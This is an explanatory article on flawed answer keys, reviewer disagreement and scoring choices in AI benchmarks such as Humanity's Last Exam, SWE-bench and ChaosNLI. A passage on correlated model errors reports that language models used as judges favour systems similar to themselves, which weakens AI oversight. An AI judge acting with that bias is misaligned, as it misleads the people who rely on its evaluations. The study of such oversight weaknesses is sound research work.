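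Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that AI developers often use to compare their best models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes how the questions were reviewed. Contributors first tried their questions on several AI models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on each question, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

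The first step is more likely to pass a question if its answer key is wrong. When a model answers correctly and the key is wrong, the model appears to have failed, so the question goes forward. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all different questions and 3% of them had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass and make up about 16% of the 13,000 that reached the human reviewers. The error rate would now be serious, though it was harmless among the submissions, and the reviewers would have to catch most of the wrong keys.

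Expert reviewers seem to have missed many errors in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI systems for science, checked these questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, judged against published literature. The Decoder adds that the original experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

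In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions using a broader definition of error. A valid question had to be consistent and specific enough to have one properly qualified solution, and a valid answer had to be correct, including its units and format. The researchers also checked the worked solution stored with each answer. Outside experts judged each part, several AI models made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts made the final decision.

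| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left as uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some of the revised questions had a faulty worked solution but a correct answer, which doesn't affect a system's score, so the table doesn't show that 73% of the answers are wrong. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at first, about half had valid answers. They judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers in this group invalid. In engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't decide whether the answers were valid.

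Whether an answer key counts as wrong can depend on how the auditor reads the question. One corrected question concerns a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because small numerical differences between hardware operations can cause rejections. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. Their reading is probably better, but an engineer who had measured the rate could defend the original key.

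### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. An AI system reads a report of a problem and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, which therefore serve as the answer key. If the tests require something that isn't in the report, correct solutions fail.

The benchmark's original review was much stricter than most. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and each task received three separate reviews. Reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if even one reviewer gave a rating of 2 or 3 or noted another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. All three reviewers had therefore passed every task in the final 500.

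OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to have flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

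| Flaw | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer could fix the problem completely and still fail the tests by giving the function another name.

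OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the 500, which is a lot for a set that had passed three unanimous reviews. To notice an unfair test, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject, and three people can easily all fail to think of one.

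Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked whether the tests for each of the 500 tasks would accept every correct solution that a competent developer might write from the description alone. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, assessed each task separately. A task counted as flawed only if both models flagged it, which happened for 117 tasks (23%).

Aggarwal and Hu also tested the pair of models on 206 tasks already classified as flawed or sound from earlier evidence. The pair flagged 89% of the flawed tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Adjusting for those rates gives an estimate that about 22% to 23% of tasks in the whole benchmark are flawed. The adjustment assumes that the models are equally accurate on ordinary tasks, which may be optimistic because many of those are less clear-cut. To be classified as sound, for example, a task needed clean ratings from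 all three human reviewers and solutions from at least 90% of the leading AI systems.

### When the reviewers are models

Benchmark builders increasingly use language models to review questions, often choosing models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Aggarwal and Hu's published counts can be used to check whether they do. Of the 94 sound tasks, Claude wrongly flagged four, and GPT wrongly flagged 17, including those four. Of the 112 flawed tasks, GPT missed seven, and Claude missed 12, including those seven.

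| 206 tasks | Expected if the mistakes were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 169 (82%) | 188 (91%) |
| Same wrong verdict | 1.5 | 11 |
| Agreed verdicts that were wrong | 0.9% | 5.9% |

These figures are close to those in the hypothetical example with the trap. The models' kappa was 0.82, which is excellent on most scales, but their agreed verdicts were wrong about seven times as often as they would have been if the models had made mistakes independently.

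Shared training data may explain part of the overlap in the two models' mistakes, but the models also had the same instructions, and some tasks were harder. Five of the seven flaws that both models missed were in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer task descriptions. The models may have been right in some of the 11 cases counted as shared mistakes. In each of the four tasks that both models flagged but reviewers had judged sound, the models identified a specific choice that the tests required and the description left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. These may be real flaws that the human reviewers missed.

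In a separate trial on 138 tasks, Aggarwal and Hu also showed the models the original programmers' solution. Agreement between the models rose from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.87, but their accuracy didn't measurably change.

Broader studies have also found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that models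 used as judges favored systems similar to themselves. A benchmark builder who uses a panel of strong models therefore gets less evidence than the same number of independent judges would provide.

Running code can remove some of this dependence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how Claude and GPT models audited 2,265 programming tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set. The models could count a task's tests as too strict only if they produced an alternative solution that the tests rejected. They reached that verdict on 1,091 tasks. Both groups of models upheld it on 963 of these, and only one group did on the other 128. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative solution, but someone still has to judge whether that solution is correct, and the models can make the same mistake in judging it.

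*Veritas* (2026) applies a similar rule to the programs that score AI agents. In the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, 27 of the 82 scoring programs examined either accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one when the auditors ran them. Such counts are best read as minimums because they exclude flaws that nobody triggered.

### When auditors disagree

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and several teams have audited them, with different results. OpenAI used an automated review and a separate group of engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a revision of the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu applied their two models to the same tasks and cite a project that collected problem reports from the public.

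| Source of the count | What counted | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | A problem that someone had reported | 119 | 16% |
| OpenAI, automated review | A broken task | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | A broken task | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that reject a reasonable correct solution | 258 | 35% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Any defect that led to repair or removal | 480 | 66% |

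Much of this range comes from different definitions. The 480 tasks include some whose instructions gave away part of the solution, which makes a task too easy. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that were too strict. The two OpenAI reviews had more similar aims, but they must disagree on at least 49 tasks, and possibly on many more if they flagged different ones. Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual tasks, just as two reviewers can each answer no ten times but rarely to the same question.

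Auditors also agree less on ordinary questions than on the clear cases used to test them. Aggarwal and Hu's two models had a kappa of 0.82 on the tasks with known status but only 0.61 on the full SWE-bench Verified. Part of the drop probably comes from skew, since flawed tasks are less common in the full benchmark. The models' ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for 57 of the 500 tasks.

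Another audit can settle some of these disputes, but only if the auditors bring new evidence, such as a calculation, a published measurement or a solution that they can run. With only the same question and guidelines, a majority of auditors can share a misreading as easily as a majority of reviewers could. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions marked as uncertain, each with a note on the expertise needed to resolve it. Forcing a verdict on those questions would have made the error rate tidier but hidden how many answers nobody on the project could confirm.

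Some disputes are about what a benchmark should measure rather than about facts. Two engineers can agree on exactly what a test checks and still disagree about whether a good programmer should have guessed the required error message. Whether the test is wrong depends on the benchmark's purpose, which its builders have to decide and write down before anyone can count the errors.

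## Comparisons of scores on disputed and undisputed questions

Removing the questions on which reviewers disagreed makes an answer key easier to defend, but it also changes the scores and sometimes the ranking of the systems. Whether the new scores are better depends on why the reviewers disagreed, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

### Two models and twenty disputed questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions and reviewers disagreed on 20 of them. Models A and B do equally well on the other 80, but A does much better on the disputed ones.

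| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 undisputed questions | 76 (95%) | 76 (95%) |
| 20 disputed questions | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 questions | 90% | 84% |
| After removing the disputed questions | 95% | 95% |

If the keys to the disputed questions are correct, A is the better model and removing those questions hides this. If all 20 keys are wrong, A answered six of the questions correctly and B answered 12, so B is better and the full benchmark ranks them in the wrong order. If the keys are no better than random, the gap is due to chance. For example, if A and B gave different answers to ten of the 20 questions, random keys would put one model at least six questions ahead about 11% of the time.

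Most real cases lie between these extremes. If a share w of the disputed keys is wrong, and the wrong keys are unrelated to which model errs, the expected gap on yes/no questions is the true gap times (1 − 2w). With a quarter of the keys wrong, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 15. The order reverses only when more than half are wrong. A set of disputed questions with several bad keys can therefore still favor the better model, although it takes more questions to see the difference. This calculation depends on the errors being unrelated, because a key based on a common misreading raises the score of any model that shares it.

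### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for it by following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Online workers saw grids of 48 images and clicked the ones they judged to belong to a named class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of them who clicked it, so it measures how widely people accepted a proposed label.

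The team drew three sets of 10,000 images from the same pool and removed incorrect images by hand. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same task.

| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
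| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. This gap is about as large as the range among all the neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few others with similar accuracy. A benchmark builder who kept only the images with the highest agreement would have reported much higher accuracy for the same systems.

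The order of the systems hardly changed, however. AlexNet, a network from 2012, trailed the top-ranked model by 26.4 points on the original test and by 28.2 on the new set with the lowest selection frequency. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce this pattern. In it, each image has one level of difficulty and each classifier one level of skill, so a more skilled classifier scores higher on any set of images.

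That model doesn't fit the example of A and B. If difficulty varied equally within both sets, two systems that scored 70% and 40% on hard questions would score roughly 98% and 90% on easy ones. A tie at 95% would suggest that the disputed questions require an ability that the others don't test, or that chance produced part of the gap. Removing disputed questions is less likely to change a ranking if they are simply harder versions of the rest.

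### Agreement that shrinks when measured again

People seemed to accept the labels in the set that matched the original frequencies as readily as the original labels, but classifiers did far worse on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching. With only about ten workers per image, some unclear images got high frequencies by luck. The new images came from a pool with many unclear ones, so these inflated frequencies were more common among them than in the original set, which earlier workers had already filtered.

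Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If many fair coins are flipped ten times each, a few will land heads every time and look identical to trick coins that always land heads. Another ten flips would tell the two apart. When the team showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the remaining noise, they attributed about 8 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop to the difference in selection frequency. The other 3.6 points (± 1.5) remained unexplained.

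A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions on which two reviewers agreed can overstate how often other reviewers would agree. Suppose 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions are clear, so that any reader gets them right 95% of the time, and the other 200 are disputed, with readers split evenly. Two reviewers will agree on about 724 clear questions and 100 disputed ones. The builder keeps these 824 and can report 100% agreement. Two new reviewers would agree on only 86% of them, compared with 82% for the first pair on the full set. The 176 discarded questions include 76 clear ones that one reviewer got wrong.

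### Accuracy at different levels of agreement

With 100 reviewers per question, a benchmark builder can tell slight disagreement from an even split. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 questions and released them as ChaosNLI. In about two thirds of the questions, a person reads a short context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The team chose these questions because only three of the five original labelers had agreed. In the rest, the person decides which of two events better explains how a story ended.

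The leading models of the time were about 90% accurate on the questions with the most human agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. Nie and colleagues conclude that the models had largely solved the high-agreement questions and were close to guessing on the low-agreement ones. They question whether comparing models on the low-agreement questions is useful.

Two of their examples show how different low-agreement questions can be. In the first, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement says she is listening to music. Three of the five original labelers chose "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither", so the additional labels settled the answer and changed the key. In the second, the context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement says the person "is falling to safety". The new labelers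 split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither". More labels won't produce a defensible key for this question, and even a better model could earn the point only by luck.

An unstable majority can explain only part of the models' errors. Nie and colleagues recruited a second panel of 100 people for a sample of 200 questions from each source. On the source with the most disagreement, the two panels' majorities matched on 86% of the questions, while the best model matched the first panel's majority on 64%. A better model could therefore have scored more than 20 points higher, so these questions could still distinguish between models. The highest achievable score would be lower on the questions with the least agreement.

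Both studies used models that are long out of date, but newer language models show a similar decline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) set aside one of three human labelers, called a text clear if the other two agreed, and then compared 13 language models with the labeler it had set aside. This is a useful check because the same person does not both define a dispute and supply its answer. Across the studies with higher human reliability, agreement averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

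The lower figure doesn't mean the models did worse than people. When two people label a text differently, a third can match at most one of them, so on average the two match the third at most half the time. The models' 0.66 is above that limit, but the comparison is unfair to the two people because their disagreement put the text in the ambiguous group.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that the choice of items can affect how language models compare with people as graders. Across three benchmarks, people reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on 3% to 50%. For summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with one another, both overall and on high-consensus items. The result could differ on contested items, so a benchmark builder who kept only high-consensus items would miss part of the comparison.

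Rankings can also match less closely on low-agreement items. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) had people and language models assess research studies with a checklist, then ranked the studies by total score. When the totals included only items with high agreement between people and models, the two rankings had correlations of about 0.58 to 0.93. When they included only low-agreement items, some correlations were near zero or negative. This result is partly built in, because items that people and models score differently will naturally produce different rankings. The result also doesn't show which ranking was better.

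### Peerify's high-agreement claims

Scientists reviewing a paper often make factual claims about it, such as that it lacks a comparison with a rival method. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can check 800 such claims. Each claim has two labels, one based on how the paper's authors replied to the reviewer and one based on the paper itself. The possible labels are supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. The same two language models proposed both sets of labels, and a person decided where the models disagreed.

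The two labels match on 175 claims (21.9%), which Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues release as a high-agreement subset. They caution that a match "is not annotator consensus" but treat it as a sign that the claim is clear. However, two unrelated sets of labels with the same published totals would match on about 163 claims, so kappa is only 0.02. Many of the 175 matches could therefore be due to chance rather than clarity.

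The scores below come from a test in which models saw ten passages found by keyword search. The scores outside the subset are calculated from the published totals, assuming that those totals count the same answers from each model as the subset scores do.

| Model | 175 matching claims | Other 625, key from authors' replies | Other 625, key from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
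| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

When the models are scored on all 800 claims with the key from the authors' replies, Qwen2.5-7B ranks first with 0.32 and o4-mini ranks last with 0.23. Removing the 625 disputed claims puts o4-mini first and Qwen2.5-7B last. Under the key from the paper, these two models have the same ranks with or without the disputed claims.

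The two keys are based on different questions, which probably explains much of the reversal. The models had to judge whether the paper supports a claim, while an author who replies may concede a point that the paper never addresses. The mix of labels also changed, with "partially supported" making up 39% of the labels from replies but only 22% of the subset. Qwen2.5-7B tends to choose "supported" or "partially supported" too often, and removing the disputed claims took away many of the questions where this tendency led to correct answers.

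### HealthBench's consensus criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, grades each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. Its Consensus subset has 3,671 examples, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each with at least one criterion validated by several physicians. The published scores don't allow a comparison between agreed and disputed material. Scores on the subset count only 34 general criteria, and physicians wrote most of the other criteria for a single conversation each, which doesn't make them disputed. A higher score on the subset may simply mean that its criteria are easier to meet.

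The gap between the subset and the full benchmark also depends on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored the model gpt-oss-120b with a different AI grader from OpenAI's. Compared with OpenAI's published results, the score rose by 6.9 points on the full benchmark and fell by 6.4 on the Consensus subset, to 84.2. The gap therefore changed by 13.3 points, which *MeditronFO* attributes to the grader.

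Physicians can agree on a criterion in the "consensus" subset, such as telling a patient when to seek emergency care, and still disagree about whether a given answer meets it clearly enough. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses the subset to train models, describes the subset's criteria as "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians who applied the 34 criteria to particular answers disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and in 25.8% of the cases involving criteria about emergency referrals. About 77% of all verdicts were positive, so overall kappa would be roughly 0.36.

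### The attenuation paradox

Educational testers met a related problem in the 1940s. Making a test's questions more consistent with one another improves the test up to a point, but beyond that the test can become worse at measuring ability. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, explains it with an argument that Ledyard Tucker made in 1946. If all questions are equally difficult and perfectly consistent, anyone who passes one question passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and 100%.

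In a small example of how this affects a ranking, five models with abilities of 1 to 5 each take three versions of a 100-question test.

| Questions | Expected scores, weakest to strongest model | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Equally difficult, perfectly consistent | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0.87 |
| Equally difficult, less consistent | 5, 15, 35, 65, 85 | 0.99 |
| Four levels of difficulty, 25 questions each | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1.00 |

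Perfectly consistent, equally difficult questions would give the same scores every time, but those scores can't distinguish the three weakest models from each other, or the two strongest. Less consistent questions separate the models better because a stronger model still passes more of them. Varying the difficulty works better still and doesn't require unreliable questions.

Loevinger's paradox is about consistency between questions, while reviewer agreement is about whether different people give the same answer to one question. The two are connected when reviewers tend to disagree on hard questions. Removing those questions leaves a test on which all strong models do well, as A and B did, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. If the disputed questions are ambiguous rather than hard, the paradox is not a reason to keep them.

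Psychologists also disagreed about how much the paradox mattered in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, found that it persisted with a better measure of validity, but over a smaller range, and that people greatly exaggerated how often it arose in real tests. Lord thought testers should ask how well a test separates people at the level where the testers have to make a decision. Engelhard (1993), in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, reports that Tucker accepted the theory but still thought it "safer for the reliabilities to be too high".

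*Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (2017) explains that a test's correlation with an outside outcome can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49, for example, can't have a correlation above 0.70 with any outcome. Because noise limits a test in this way, the paradox doesn't justify careless questions. But considering only consistency may be the more common mistake. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (2022) argues that builders of psychological scales often choose items for consistency and overlook validity.

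Removing disputed questions can also leave a benchmark without some of the material it was meant to test. Suppose 15 of 100 questions ask whether a passage leaves something unstated, and reviewers disagree on 12 of them because absence is hard to confirm. Removing those 12 leaves three. The remaining three may have excellent answer keys, but the benchmark now hardly tests this ability, and its name and description probably won't have changed. Builders can check for this by counting the questions of each type before and after removal.

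### The case for a single key

When a system loses a point on a scored test, the test's builders should be able to justify the expected answer to the system's developer with a calculation, a passage or a published measurement. On a disputed question, they may have only an adjudicator's preference. If developers then train systems to score higher, the systems will learn that preference.

Some decisions also have to be yes or no. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, point out that a website must either remove a comment or leave it up, however divided its users are. A benchmark for a system that makes this decision has to score the decision itself, because a score for describing the users' disagreement wouldn't show whether the comment was removed.

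The ImageNet results also support using a single answer key. If easy and hard questions put systems in nearly the same order, a smaller test with sound keys will rank them about as well, provided that the best systems haven't reached the top of the scale.

### The case for keeping disagreement

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called the idea of one correct label for every item a myth. They argued that disagreement can reveal a vague sentence, a poor set of categories or a careless annotator, and that researchers lose this information when they discard disagreement. Barbara Plank argued similarly in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that researchers should treat plausible variation in labels as a fact about language and people, separate it from error, and account for it when they collect data, train models and evaluate them.

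In ChaosNLI, a second large panel's distributions of answers were much closer to the first panel's than any model's were. This gives some support to the view that disagreement reflects more than carelessness, because carelessness alone would often produce a different split the second time.

Gordon and colleagues measured how much disagreement is lost when each item has a single correct answer. They took individual people's labels and tried to remove slips, using cases where the same person had labeled the same item twice. For example, suppose six of ten people call a comment toxic. When people label such comments again, they change their answer 29% of the time. From this rate, the method estimates that 54% of the labels are settled judgements of "toxic", 28% are settled judgements of "not toxic" and 18% are slips. It then compares the system's one decision with each person's settled judgement.

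On a set of online comments, this lowered one model's ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726. With a single answer key, ROC AUC is the chance that a system rates a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing scores 0.5. The team also calculated the score a system would get by matching the majority label on every item.

| Task | Score for always matching the majority | Measure |
|---|---|---|
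| Toxic comments | 0.734 | ROC AUC |
| Credibility of news articles | 62.6% | Accuracy |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.5% | Accuracy |
| Objects in small images | 91.1% | Accuracy |
| Meaning of a word in context | 99.7% | Accuracy |

The toxicity model's adjusted score is 0.726, close to the 0.734 it would get by matching the majority every time. Many people would disagree with its decisions, even though its ordinary score of 0.973 is nearly perfect, and matching the majority more often would hardly help. For word meanings, the same adjustment changes the score almost not at all, so a single answer key is adequate.

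These figures suggest that the right policy depends on the question. If a passage states when a bridge opened, a reviewer who misreads the date has made a mistake that the benchmark shouldn't preserve. But informed people may still disagree, even after reading carefully, about whether a comment is toxic or a medical answer is cautious enough. Many benchmarks contain both kinds of question, and builders can't tell them apart by agreement rate, so they have to ask reviewers why they chose their answers.

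### Alternatives to removal

Builders who keep disputed questions can score them in several ways. The table uses the example of models A and B, with the assumption that 70% of a large panel of reviewers gave the keyed answer to each disputed question and 30% gave the other.

| Treatment of the 20 disputed questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them with a single key | 90.0% | 84.0% |
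| Remove them | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Report them separately | 95% and 70% | 95% and 40% |
| Accept either answer | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Give credit equal to the share of reviewers who chose the answer | 87.6% | 85.2% |

**Reporting disputed questions separately** keeps the most information and takes little effort. Readers who trust the disputed keys can combine the two scores, and others can ignore the score on disputed questions. But the disputed set is often small. With 20 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 48% to 85% for A and 22% to 61% for B, so they overlap. The builder should also explain why each question was disputed, because a score on a mixture of hard questions and faulty ones is difficult to interpret.

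Accepting several answers works when a question has more than one good answer but most answers are still wrong, such as a request for a synonym or for any passage that proves a claim. It is useless for yes/no questions, because accepting both answers marks every system correct. Like storing several sets of evidence, it also makes lucky matches more common.

One way to score against the spread of answers, used in the table, is to give each answer partial credit equal to the share of reviewers who chose it. If 70% of reviewers said yes, a "yes" earns 0.7 and a "no" earns 0.3. This reduces the gap between A and B on the disputed questions from 30 points to 12. If reviewers had split evenly, the gap would be zero.

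In the other version, a system gives a probability for each label, and the score measures how close these probabilities are to the distribution of reviewers' labels. Nie and colleagues recommend this for tasks like theirs, which study how people interpret language. It can rank systems very differently from accuracy. On the ChaosNLI source with the most disagreement, BERT-base had the second-lowest accuracy of nine models but came closest to the human distribution on their main measure. Giving every label the same probability scored slightly better than all nine. The developers hadn't built these models to predict a spread of opinion, so the result mostly shows that a model's accuracy and its closeness to the human distribution are different qualities.

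Both versions need far more reviewers than most benchmarks have. With two reviewers, the only possible splits on a yes/no question are 100 to 0 and 50 to 50. If the true split is 50 to 50, the standard error of the measured percentage is about 16 points with ten reviewers and 5 points with 100. ChaosNLI took 464,500 labels and about a month to collect. Nie and colleagues paid workers up to $0.50 for every ten questions, or about $23,000 at that rate. Specialist questions would cost much more, because fewer people can answer them and each question takes longer.

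The larger problem is that a spread of answers includes people's mistakes. If 70% of reviewers misread a passage in the same way, a system that reads it correctly scores 0.3 and one that repeats the misreading scores 0.7. For a factual question, benchmark builders would do better to find the right answer or set the question aside than to reward systems for matching the reviewers.
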